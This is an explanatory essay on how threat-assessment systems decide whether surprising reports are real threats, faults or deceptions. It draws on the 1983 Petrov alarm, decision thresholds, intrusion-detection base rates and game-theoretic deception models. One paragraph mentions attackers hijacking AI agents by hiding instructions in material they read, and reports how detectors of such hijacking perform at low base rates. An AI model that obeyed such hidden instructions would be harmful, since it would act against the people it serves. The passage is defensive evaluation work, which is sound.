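# How automated threat-assessment systems handle unexpected reports that may be deliberate deception

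## What the system must decide when a report surprises it

A threat-assessment system uses incoming reports to judge whether a threat is present. The reports may come from satellites, radars, computer network logs, or people who phone in what they have seen. Some systems pass the judgement to a person, who decides what to do, while others act on it themselves. Nearly all the reports describe routine events, such as weather, scheduled flights, or staff logging on in the morning. Unexpected reports, which are those that the system's model of normal events makes improbable, are harder to judge because they can come from an attack, a broken sensor, or an adversary trying to deceive the system.

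Threat-assessment systems in different fields follow much the same steps. They receive a signal, classify it, and then issue a warning or act. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the satellites of the US Defense Support Program detect missile launches. Each satellite sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 infrared detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. Software removes the slowly varying background, and the satellite sends any spot brighter than a set level to the ground. A comparison with the sweeps just before and after removes the spots that stayed in place, since a missile under power will usually have moved, and the remaining spots are possible launches.

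An air-defence system checks a radar track against flight plans and the aircraft's radio identification, labels the aircraft friendly, civilian or hostile, and may fire on it. An intrusion-detection system compares network traffic with known attack patterns or with the network's normal traffic, and raises an alert or cuts the connection. A cockpit terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position, height and path with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up, sometimes wrongly.

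### Threat, fault or deception

An unexpected report has three broad explanations. The threat may be real. The report may result from a fault, meaning any unintended error in equipment, software, data or procedure, such as when somebody loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer in 1979. Or the report may be a deception, meaning a signal, message or object that an adversary has arranged to make the system reach a false conclusion.

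The possible explanations for a surprising report are hard to tell apart from inside a control room. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the Northern Lights. As Forden and colleagues reconstruct it, the rocket's spent third stage trailed behind at about the distance and speed of a Trident missile's discarded first stage, and the nosecone came off at about the same height and speed as a Trident's. The rocket was heading away from Russia, which should have been reassuring, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear warhead exploding there could have blinded the radars before the main attack. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

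The radars had measured a real object correctly, but it was matched to the wrong thing. Nobody intended this mistake, so it counts as a fault.

The explanation for a surprising report affects what to do next. A crew that traces the report to a fault can discard it and repair the equipment. But if they find that it was a deception, they have learned that someone staged it and may be planning something else while everyone is looking at the fake.

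### The words for errors and odds

A false alarm is a warning of, or response to, a threat that does not exist, whether a fault or a deception caused it. A miss is a real threat that the system does not warn of or respond to. With the same sensors and information, reducing one usually increases the other. A system that reacts to fainter signals will detect more attacks, but it will also mistake more harmless things, such as clouds, for attacks. How sensitive the system should be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

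The base rate is how often an event occurs among all the cases the system sees. When it is low, most alerts can be false even if the detector is rarely wrong. Suppose an intrusion detector examines a million connections a day, ten of them hostile. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless connections, it produces about a thousand false alarms a day alongside the ten true ones, so any given alert has roughly a one in a hundred chance of being real.

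The system starts with a prior probability, its estimate of a threat before the report arrives, and revises it to an updated probability that takes the report into account. How far the estimate should move depends on how much more likely such a report is when the threat is real than when it isn't. Where attacks are common, the prior can be the base rate, calculated from the record of past attacks. There is no such record for nuclear attacks, so the prior has to come from judgement about the current political situation and what an enemy would plausibly do.

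### What an adversary wants from the system

An adversary may want to cause either a false alarm or a miss. A false alarm can make the defender fire scarce missiles, reveal where its batteries are, shut down its own network, or start a war. A miss lets a real attack through, and an adversary can cause one by making the real warning look like another false alarm.

There are examples of both worries from the early 1980s. William Schneider Jr., a former US under secretary of state who had seen classified reports on the operations, recalled American squadrons flying straight at Soviet airspace, setting off radars and alerts, then turning away at the last minute. The flights seem to have been used to probe Soviet radars and show what American forces could do. They would also have been a good way to teach Soviet crews that approaching bombers turn back. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet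 leadership worried that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for autumn 1983, was cover for an actual invasion.

Engineers know a good deal about removing noise from warning sensors, but deception is a different problem because an adversary designs it to resemble the evidence the system trusts. The American satellites, for example, filter out sunlight by comparing sweeps ten seconds apart. This works because most natural bright spots hardly move between sweeps, and sunlight does not adapt to the filter. An adversary who learned of the rule would supply a source that moves.

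Noise also tends to affect one kind of sensor and not another, while an adversary can plan to corrupt both. Past records are a much better guide to noise than to deception. Russian satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, which over the years gave their operators what Forden and colleagues call an enviable database of natural phenomena. Operators can learn a lot about clouds from such a database, but very little about what an enemy will try next year, particularly an enemy who has watched the defences improve.

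### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The network, called Oko ("eye"), was designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving their silos in the United States. Tensions were high that month because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard.

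The system reported a launch. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren, a red screen showing the word "launch", and a reliability rating of "highest". About a minute later the system reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His instructions were to rely on the computer readouts, but he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

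Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm, most often the number of missiles. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike of hundreds of missiles, and he said in a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal that anyone launching such an attack "would have to be completely crazy". In statistical terms, he had a low prior for a war that opened with five missiles.

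Petrov also distrusted the satellites, with some cause. Oko had gone on combat duty only in 1982, and Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. His third reason was that the alert seemed too good. He told the BBC that it had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances.

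He also never received corroboration. Operators who were also watching the American missile fields told him they could see no missiles. Physics Today adds that ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Forden and colleagues estimate that satellites could give warning perhaps 30 minutes before impact and radars at most 15, because radars cannot detect warheads until they climb above the horizon. Even in a real attack, then, the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he made his call after two minutes. If so, the lack of radar detections may have reassured him afterwards, but it could hardly have been a reason for the call.

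Petrov said in 2004 that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. He was recalling events from decades earlier, and his accounts do not all agree. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian policy institute, notes that in some interviews he said the operators' failure to see missiles helped him decide, while in others he said he had orders not to use their information at all.

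The same article disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. It argues that his duty was to report, and that a main warning centre would then have checked the data against other systems before anything reached the people who could order a launch. That part of the argument relies on one retired general, but it fits better-documented work. According to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), the Soviet military never treated launching on a warning as its main option. The BBC's statement that retaliation would have been almost certain therefore looks too strong. Petrov still made a good decision under pressure, and he could not have known how his superiors would respond to a mistaken report.

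The alarm was a fault, and nobody staged it. The usual explanation is that near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues acknowledge that the clouds are a guess, though their analysis of the geometry supports it. Podvig reports that later accounts blamed software that could not handle sun reflections. The two explanations are compatible, since the software had to classify the reflected light as missiles before the system could report five of them.

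The designers had chosen the satellites' low-angle view of the missile fields to keep sunlight out. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

### Which of Petrov's reasons would hold against a deception

An adversary may instead have arranged the report, either by faking an attack to provoke a response or by launching a small real attack meant to look like a glitch.

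The argument from numbers is weak in both cases. Anyone who knew enough about Soviet thinking to fake an attack would have faked hundreds of missiles, so the test would expose only a careless forger. And an attacker who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss five missiles might open with five. Analysts had a similar worry in the 1995 alarm, when a single missile might have been clearing the way for the rest. A small number is still a reason to wait. Five real warheads would have been catastrophic where they fell, but Podvig writes that the Soviet military was apparently confident that enough forces would survive a small attack to retaliate.

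Distrusting a new system is a sensible precaution against faults, but it means giving less weight to every report, including the true ones. An adversary who knew that the crews distrusted their satellites could count on them to discount a true warning.

Petrov distrusted the alert partly because it was so clean. Of his reasons, this one sounds the most like a suspicion of trickery, but it is also the weakest. A real launch seen against black space should look clean too, and a forger who had heard of this test could add a few flaws.

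Missing corroboration is the most reliable warning sign, provided that the second source is independent. A faked flash of infrared light doesn't create a radar echo. Podvig explains that the Soviet plan relied on this by using radars as a second layer that worked on different physical principles from the satellites. According to the Nautilus Institute, US Strategic Command follows the same principle of "dual phenomenology" when it judges how serious a possible launch is.

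The operators who saw no missiles may not have been an independent check on the alarm. Oko satellites carried smaller telescopes that gave the crew an auxiliary view. If the operators were looking at that view, it came from the same spacecraft to the same ground station as the alarm. It was a useful check against detector error, but an adversary who had got into the data link could have altered both the view and the alarm.

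Even the radars would have settled only part of the question. If they detect nothing after real warheads should have come into view, that is evidence that the reported attack is fake, but in 1983 waiting that long would have used about half of the available warning time. The evidence is much weaker if the adversary can blind the radars.

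## Setting the point at which the system acts

Any threat-assessment system needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how probable a threat must be before it responds, because it may have to decide while a report is still in doubt. Petrov faced the same difficulty when he put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and still had to report something to headquarters.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the updated probability that the threat is real. If the system responds and there is no threat, the response was needless and costs C, which covers things like fuel and disruption. If the system holds back and the threat is real, that costs M, the extra loss compared with having responded. Nobody knows yet which case applies, so the comparison has to be between averages. Responding costs (1 − p) × C on average, and holding back costs p × M. Responding is cheaper when

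p × M > (1 − p) × C

and rearranging this gives the action threshold:

p > C / (C + M)

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so they can be measured in any unit.

M includes only the extra loss from not responding, because a raid may do some damage even when the defenders respond, and that damage is no reason to respond. If sending ships would prevent only half the harm, M is about half the harm, and the threshold rises.

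*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for automated classifiers. Under the rule, it can be right to act as if one explanation were true even when another is more probable. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### A coastal radar station

Suppose an automated radar station guards a harbour and can send out patrol ships. One night it detects a tight group of fast contacts heading for the coast. They could be a raid, a radar fault, or a deception, such as a few small boats towing reflectors. The figures below are invented.

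| Explanation | Chance in any hour | Chance that it produces this report | Such reports in 100,000 hours | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 9 | 20% |
| Fault | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 11% |
| Deception | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 68% |

The fourth column shows where the probabilities come from. In 100,000 hours, a little over eleven years, the station can expect ten raids, nine of which will produce this report. It can also expect 100 faults, which produce five such reports, and 50 deceptions, which produce 30. Nine of the 44 reports therefore come from raids, so the chance that a report indicates a raid is about 20%.

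This assumes that ordinary traffic never produces such a report. If it produced one every 10,000 hours, there would be about ten more reports, and the chance of a raid would fall to about 17%.

Now suppose a needless sortie does 1 unit of harm and a missed raid does 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The 20% chance of a real raid is well above that, so the station should send the ships even though the report is probably a deception. Over the eleven years, responding to all 44 reports would mean 35 needless sorties, or 35 units of harm. A commander who always acted on the most likely explanation would ignore every report and miss nine raids, for 180 units of harm.

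Responding to a deception can be worse than responding to a fault, because whoever staged the report may want the ships out of the way so that something else can get into the harbour. Suppose the loss from responding to a deception rises to 6, while the loss from responding to a fault stays at 1. Responding to every report now leads to a total loss of 5 × 1 + 30 × 6 = 185, compared with 180 for ignoring them all. The average loss per report is 4.20 for responding and 4.09 for ignoring, so the station should now keep its ships in port.

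In both versions, the probabilities are the same and deception is the most likely explanation, but the right action is different. Knowing which explanation is most likely is therefore not enough to decide what to do.

The second result is also very close. Responding would again have the lower expected loss if the loss from a missed raid were 20.6 instead of 20, or if raids came 1.03 times in 10,000 hours instead of once. Nobody can estimate a raid rate to within 3%, so it is sensible to treat the two options as about equal and look for a third with a lower expected loss, such as checking a second sensor first.

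When some false alarms do more harm than others, C is the average harm. Here that is 185/35, or about 5.3, which raises the threshold to 20.9%, just above the 20.5% chance of a raid. The average depends on how many of the false reports are deceptions, so a station that only estimates "threat or no threat" cannot calculate it.

### Listing and estimating the costs

Computer security has some of the more detailed attempts to write these costs down. Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, separate the damage an attack does, the cost of responding, and the cost of running the detector. The cost of a false alarm is the cost of the response plus a penalty for interrupting legitimate work. If the system cuts off a genuine user, the penalty can be as large as the damage from an attack that blocks the same service.

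The scores are relative. An attack that gives an outsider full control of a machine scores 100 for damage and 60 for the response, so responding is worthwhile. An outsider's probe of the network scores 2 for damage and 5 or 7 for the response, so the system should only log it. The scores also depend on the target. An attack that blocks a service has a base damage of 30, multiplied by 5 for a firewall and by 2 for a Unix workstation.

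Lee and colleagues advise against trying to express every loss in money, because earlier work on risk found that full quantification usually misleads. The relative sizes of the losses are enough to set the threshold.

It is easy to count the same thing twice. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and cites a widely used set of bank loan data that breaks this rule. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. The equivalent mistake at the radar station would be to count both the saved harbour as a gain from responding and the lost harbour as a cost of holding back. That would double M and cut the threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%.

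Officers who can't put a number on the harm of a missed raid may still be able to say how many sorties they would accept to meet one real raid. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how doctors can set a threshold for cancer biopsies in the same way. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous tumour has a threshold of 10%, and is treating a missed tumour as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. An officer who would accept at most 21 sorties to meet one real raid has the radar station's threshold of 4.8%.

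Some of the harm from a needless response comes later. Crews who have repeatedly chased nothing may lose trust and be slower to leave port the next time. If each needless sortie raised the chance of missing the next raid by one percentage point, that would add 0.2 to C. Needless sorties could also cause escalation if a neighbouring navy saw ships leaving at speed and took them for an attack. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a clash with a harm of 2,000 would add another 2. Together, these raise C to 3.2 and the threshold to about 14%. In the version where every needless sortie does the same harm, the station should still respond.

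When people disagree about the size of a loss, it helps to find the value at which the decision would change. In the first version of the example, sending the ships is better as long as the loss from a missed raid is more than about 3.9. An officer who puts that loss at 10 and one who puts it at 100 should therefore both send the ships. In the second version the threshold is 20.6, so the two officers should make different decisions. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing options across the whole range of reasonable preferences instead of settling on one.

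The formula can give absurd answers when a missed raid would be catastrophic. If a missed raid did more than 9,999 times as much harm as a needless sortie, the threshold would fall below 1 in 10,000, which is the chance of a raid in any ordinary hour. The ships would then have to stay at sea all the time, even without a report. Anyone who gets this answer should check whether C, the harm from a needless sortie, is too low, since staying at sea wears out ships and tires crews.

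In nuclear warning, both mistakes can be catastrophic. A needless launch would start a nuclear war. The extra harm from not launching, M, is whatever the country loses by waiting until warheads land, which is less if its forces can survive and retaliate. Podvig's account of Soviet confidence in being able to retaliate suggests that M was smaller than it first sounds. If a needless launch were ten times worse than waiting, the threshold for launching would be a 91% probability of a real attack, far above Petrov's even odds. The threshold for telephoning headquarters would be much lower, because a needless call does little harm.

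### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

The threshold is only useful if p is roughly right, and a low base rate makes p easy to overestimate, especially in computer networks.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analyzed a small computer installation with a few dozen users. Each day the installation produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. The base rate of records affected by intrusions is therefore about 2 in 100,000.

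The share of the detector's alarms that are real depends far more on its false-alarm rate than on its detection rate. If it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms will be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which is more realistic, and its false-alarm rate stays the same, the figure is still about 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

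Axelsson then compared this with published tests. A few detectors came close to the rate of 1 in 100,000, but several produced false alarms at ten to a thousand times that rate. He doubted that anyone would keep reading such alarms. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false, though nobody had yet tested this in computer security. He acknowledged that his base rate was a subjective estimate.

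Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured some of what Axelsson had to assume. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, they examined 115 million network alerts recorded over four years at a US supercomputing centre. Staff there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack.

Many of the other alerts were not exactly errors. At least 27% concerned attacks that had failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, alerts that correctly identify an event with a legitimate explanation, such as an old program that the centre has decided to keep. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alerts without information about what the organisation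 considers normal.

The detector at the supercomputing centre also missed attacks. Yang and colleagues checked eleven successful attacks and found four that network alerts could not have revealed. Their figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so a bank's figures might be quite different.

The same problem has reappeared with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for such hijacking or other abnormal behaviour. In the mixed test sets, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, probably far more than a working security team would see.

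In one test, a detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of the detector's alerts were real, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. AUROC doesn't show any of this because it doesn't depend on the base rate, the proportion of sessions that are attacks.

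Since the base rate is usually uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting what share of alerts would be real for a range of plausible base rates. In its worked example, this share varies more than tenfold for the same defence.

A detector can be useful even when a low share of its alerts are real. If 7.6% were real, an alert would still be above the radar station's original threshold of 4.8%. The acceptable share depends on how burdensome the response is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes this point about fraud, where more false alarms can be justified when the response is phoning a customer back before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers policies that wait for further signals before acting.

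Even quick checks take staff time, though, and the formula assumes someone is free to respond. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, therefore rank alerts by risk, so that analysts can start at the top and work down until they run out of time. Their method raises an alert's score when, for example, several different rules fire on the same machine within a short period. Its average AUROC across eight datasets was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by each alert's severity label.

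Ranking alerts is a sensible way to use limited time, but it makes the threshold depend on staffing. On a busy day, analysts may never reach an alert that would have been worth checking on a quiet one. If that happens often, the harm from missed attacks is a reason to hire more analysts.

### Objections to expected cost

The most obvious objection to this method is that someone has to invent the priors when there is no record of past attacks. Writing "1 in 10,000" for a harbour that has never been raided may make a guess look more reliable than it is. The officers could try several values, as with a disputed cost, but in a close case the decision will depend on which value they use.

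Averages are also a less reliable guide when the stakes are extreme. They work well for a security team that handles thousands of alerts a day, because its losses and savings have time to balance out. But a government may decide only once whether to launch nuclear weapons, and it may reasonably refuse to treat a small chance of destruction as equivalent to a certain but much smaller loss.

A designer can instead limit false alarms directly. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) describes the standard version, the Neyman-Pearson approach. The designer sets a maximum false-alarm rate and chooses the rule that misses the fewest attacks within that limit. This doesn't require a prior probability of an attack.

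The radar station could apply the idea by limiting itself to one needless sortie a year. It receives about three false reports of this kind a year, so it could respond to only about one report in three, perhaps chosen at random. It would then ignore about two-thirds of the raids that produce such reports. Whoever set the limit would be judging how bad a missed raid is, even without writing that judgement down. The station would still need to know how often faults and deceptions occur.

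Another alternative is a worst-case rule, often called minimax, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At the radar station, the worst outcome of responding is a loss of 6 and the worst outcome of holding back is a loss of 20, so the ships should go. This rule avoids the argument about priors by ignoring probability, so the answer would be the same if raids came once in a million years. An adversary could then empty the harbour at any time with any report that might conceivably be a raid.

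A purely worst-case view can also overestimate the adversary. Minimax testing assumes that the attacker cares only about beating the detector. Yasodharan and Loiseau instead assume that some methods of attack take more of the attacker's resources than others. In their model, as the detector gathers more data, its errors shrink at the same rate as if the attacker could use only the method that takes the fewest resources. This mathematical result depends on particular assumptions, but it suggests that defenders should consider what resources an attack would require. The attacker may also adapt to the threshold.

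A compromise is to apply the worst-case rule only to priors that informed people would defend. Suppose the officers agree that raids come somewhere between once in 5,000 hours and once in 20,000, and that responding to a deception carries a loss of 6. The average loss per report is then at most about 6.8 for holding back, if raids come once in 5,000 hours, and at most about 4.7 for responding, if they come once in 20,000. The station should therefore send the ships under this rule, whereas the single guess of 1 in 10,000 narrowly favoured keeping them in port.

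This seems the best of the options when the stakes are high and the records are thin. It still takes account of probability, but a small error in one guess doesn't decide the outcome. The officers have to agree on the range before the report arrives, because under pressure they could easily choose one that gave the answer they already wanted.

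## Estimating how likely a deception is

The radar station example used a rate of one deception every 2,000 hours, and in the closer version a slightly lower rate would have changed the decision. A deception rate is harder to estimate than a radar's failure rate because an adversary chooses when to stage a deception and can plan around the defender's habits.

### Why past frequency is a poor guide

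A log of past deceptions contains only the ones that somebody discovered. A successful deception may have been recorded as a raid that turned back or as a radar fault. The log may also cover a period when the adversary had little to gain from deception. A hostile navy that has staged no deceptions for five years may be saving its most effective one for the week of an invasion.

The rate of deception also depends on the defender's own rule for responding. With the station's original losses, a missed raid does 20 times as much harm as a needless sortie, so responding to every report is worthwhile as long as there are no more than 20 false reports for each real raid. The station faces nine raids in 100,000 hours, which justifies up to 180 needless sorties. Faults cause five of these, leaving room for 175 fakes, almost six times the 30 it receives now.

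The limit is much lower if responding to a fake does more harm. If each response to a fake causes a loss of 6, the station can tolerate only about 29 fakes, or a little over three for every raid.

An adversary who knows the rule can try to push the number of fakes past the limit. The station would then do better to keep its ships in port, and the adversary could stop faking and start raiding. Once most reports were real, the station would do better to respond, and fakes would become worthwhile again. An adversary who can watch the ships leave port can therefore exploit either fixed rule.

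### Questions about the adversary

An assessor can also ask about the adversary instead of counting old cases. The questions are who would gain if the report were believed, whether they could have produced it, what they would have to spend or give up to do so, and which signs of a real attack they would probably fail to fake.

Intelligence agencies teach analysts set procedures, called structured analytic techniques, for questions like these. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as an aid for working with incomplete and ambiguous information. One technique, deception detection, consists of four checklists: MOM (motive, opportunity and means), POP (past opposition practices), MOSES (manipulability of sources) and EVE (evaluation of evidence). The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits the checklists to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst.

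*Deception Detection*, an anonymous guide on the IrregularChat Wiki, describes the first checklist, in which the analyst asks what the source stands to gain or lose, whether it controls the flow of information, and whether it has the resources and skill to deceive. The guide recommends the technique whenever a source may have a reason to deceive, such as a foreign government or a competitor. That condition always holds for a station watching a hostile navy, so it would be more practical to use the checklist when a report calls for a disruptive action that an adversary would want, such as emptying the harbour of ships.

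Motive alone is weak evidence of deception. A hostile navy has a motive both to fake a raid and to carry one out, so finding that it is hostile raises the probability of both. Evidence is useful when it favors one over the other. If the navy has plenty of reflectors and its fast boats are in dry dock, a fake becomes much more likely than a raid. Past practice also helps, because it is a better guide to the methods an adversary knows than to how often it will use them.

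Signs that are hard to fake can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose towed reflectors usually drift out of formation in a sharp turn, so that the contacts hold formation in 90% of raids, 10% of deceptions and 20% of faults. About 12 of the station's 44 reports would then show contacts holding formation, and eight of those would be raids. Contacts that held formation would raise the chance of a raid from 20% to 67%, while contacts that drifted would lower it to about 3%, below the station's original threshold.

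But if the adversary learned to keep the reflectors in line in 80% of its deceptions, contacts holding formation would raise the chance of a raid to only 24%, so a sign like this is worth keeping secret.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built similar questions into RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), a program to develop software that predicts an enemy's moves in city fighting. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe three ways to look for deception:

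- Find which explanation would benefit the enemy most if friendly forces accepted it.
- Work out what each possible enemy plan requires, to see which plans the enemy is more likely to hide or fake.
- Compare earlier predictions with the current evidence, and look for differences that nothing else explains.

RAID's deception module also weighed what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception against what it would gain if the deception worked. Kott and Ownby recognised that an enemy could use the software's pattern-matching to deceive it.

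### Deception as a signalling game

Game theory offers a way to work out how often an adversary should deceive, given what each side wants. In a signalling game, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver who doesn't. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector that sometimes notices when the message is false. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, set out the same game in four steps:

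1. Chance settles the true state, for example "raid" or "no raid". Both sides know the probability of each.
2. The sender sees the true state and chooses a message, which may be true or false.
3. The detector raises an alarm or stays silent. The probability of an alarm is β (the true-positive rate) if the message is false, and α (the false-positive rate) if it is true.
4. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, updates its belief about the true state, and acts.

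The receiver tries to match its action to the true state, and the sender tries to prevent this. At the radar station, the sender would be a hostile navy that can fake a raid or hide a real one.

Suppose that on a tense night the officers put the chance of a raid at 30%, and the navy makes the radar show a raid whether or not one is coming. The radar picture then tells the officers nothing, and only the detector can help. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.9. If the detector raises an alarm, the chance of a raid is

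(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%

If the detector stays silent, the chance of a raid is 75%. Both chances are above the station's original threshold of 4.8%, so the ships should go whether or not the alarm sounds. With a better detector, whose α is only 0.1, an alarm would lower the chance of a raid to 4.5%, and the ships should stay in port.

#### The equilibria

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In an equilibrium of this game, the sender can't use a different message for each state, because the receiver would then learn the truth and the sender would do better by switching strategies.

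When one state is much more probable than the other, given the stakes, the sender can use the same message in both. The receiver then acts on the prior probability and ignores the message and the detector.

In a middle range of probabilities the detector does matter, and both sides have to randomise. To see why, suppose the receiver always believed a detector with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.9. A false message would mislead the receiver 10% of the time, when the detector missed it, but a true message would do so 30% of the time, when the detector raised a false alarm. A sender trying to mislead the receiver would therefore always tell the truth. The receiver should then ignore the alarms, but once it did, the sender could go back to lying.

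In equilibrium, the receiver believes the message when there is no alarm, and acts against it about 83% of the time when there is one. True and false messages then each mislead the receiver 25% of the time, so the sender gains nothing by changing how often it lies. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the receiver's expected result stays the same whatever the sender does. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know how often the sender lies, which is useful when it has no record of past deceptions. It still needs to know the probability of a real attack, to tell whether that probability is in the middle range.

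#### What a better detector changes

A better detector widens the range of prior probabilities of a raid in which its alarms affect the decision. With the station's original losses, an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.9, that range is about 1.6% to 13%. Lowering α to 0.1 widens it to roughly 0.6% to 31%.

The balance between the detector's two kinds of error also affects how often the sender lies. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if its false-alarm rate is higher than its rate of missed deceptions, and conservative if the reverse is true. They prove that when the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally harmful, the sender tells the truth at least half the time against an aggressive detector and at most half the time against a conservative one. This result excludes the extreme priors where more than one equilibrium is possible. In the middle range of priors, for example, the sender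 tells the truth 75% of the time against a detector with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.9, but only 25% of the time against one with an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.7.

The receiver is right 75% of the time with either detector, so more truthful messages don't necessarily help the receiver. Accuracy rises to 80% when α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, which balances the two kinds of error. The paper's numerical examples show the same pattern, but the paper leaves a general proof for later work.

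A better detector can help the deceiver. Pawlick and colleagues apply the game to honeypots, fake computers that a company places on its network to attract attackers. The company is the sender and the attacker is the receiver. If one machine in ten is a honeypot and the attacker can't tell them apart well, the attacker attacks every machine. An attacker with a better detector sometimes holds back, which spares some of the real machines. But if four machines in ten are honeypots, the company does best when the attacker has the worst detector.

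### When the attacker can choose how to hide

In the signalling game, every false message is equally easy to send. Yasodharan and Loiseau instead let the attacker choose among methods that carry different penalties. Each visitor to the system is either a normal user or an attacker, with a fixed probability of each. A normal user produces data with a known pattern. An attacker picks a pattern from a set of options, incurs the penalty for that option, and gains if the defender mistakes the data for a normal user's. The defender tries to minimize a weighted total of misses and false alarms.

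In equilibrium, the defender compares the probability of the data given an attacker with their probability given a normal user, and declares an attack if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The attacker may randomise among its options, so the defender has to average over them.

As the defender gets more data, the attacker increasingly chooses the method that uses the fewest resources. With enough data, the defender will catch almost any method, so using more resources to hide gains the attacker very little.

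This holds only if none of the attacker's options looks too much like normal behaviour. One of the paper's simulations breaks that condition. Normal users produce a "1" half the time, and the attacker can choose any rate from 60% to 90%, with the smallest penalty at 90%. A rate nearer to 60% carries a larger penalty but is harder to tell from normal, so the attacker can gain by choosing it. The defender's errors shrank at less than a third of the rate predicted for the 90% option.

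When a defender has plenty of data and every fake looks clearly different from normal, the defender can reasonably concentrate on cheap fakes. A single surprising report provides much less data, so an expensive fake may still be worth the adversary's money.

#### What the games leave out

Both games take the probability of an attack as known. Instead of a guess about how often the adversary will lie, or by which method, they need estimates of what each side stands to gain and lose. In the signalling game, both sides know everything, including the detector's error rates, except the true state, and neither side can tamper with the detector. Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that the defender knows the attacker's options and their costs. They argue that people can estimate such costs to some extent in fields like image forensics, but it would be much harder for a secret military programme.

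The signalling game also assumes that the sender loses nothing by lying. That is reasonable for an email, but not for a navy that has to send out boats to deceive and may lose them. In the hypothesis-testing game, the attacker chooses a general pattern and chance produces the individual pieces of data, whereas a careful forger could shape each piece. Neither game includes faults as a separate explanation. The games are therefore more useful for comparing detectors and rules than for estimating the probability that a single report is deceptive.

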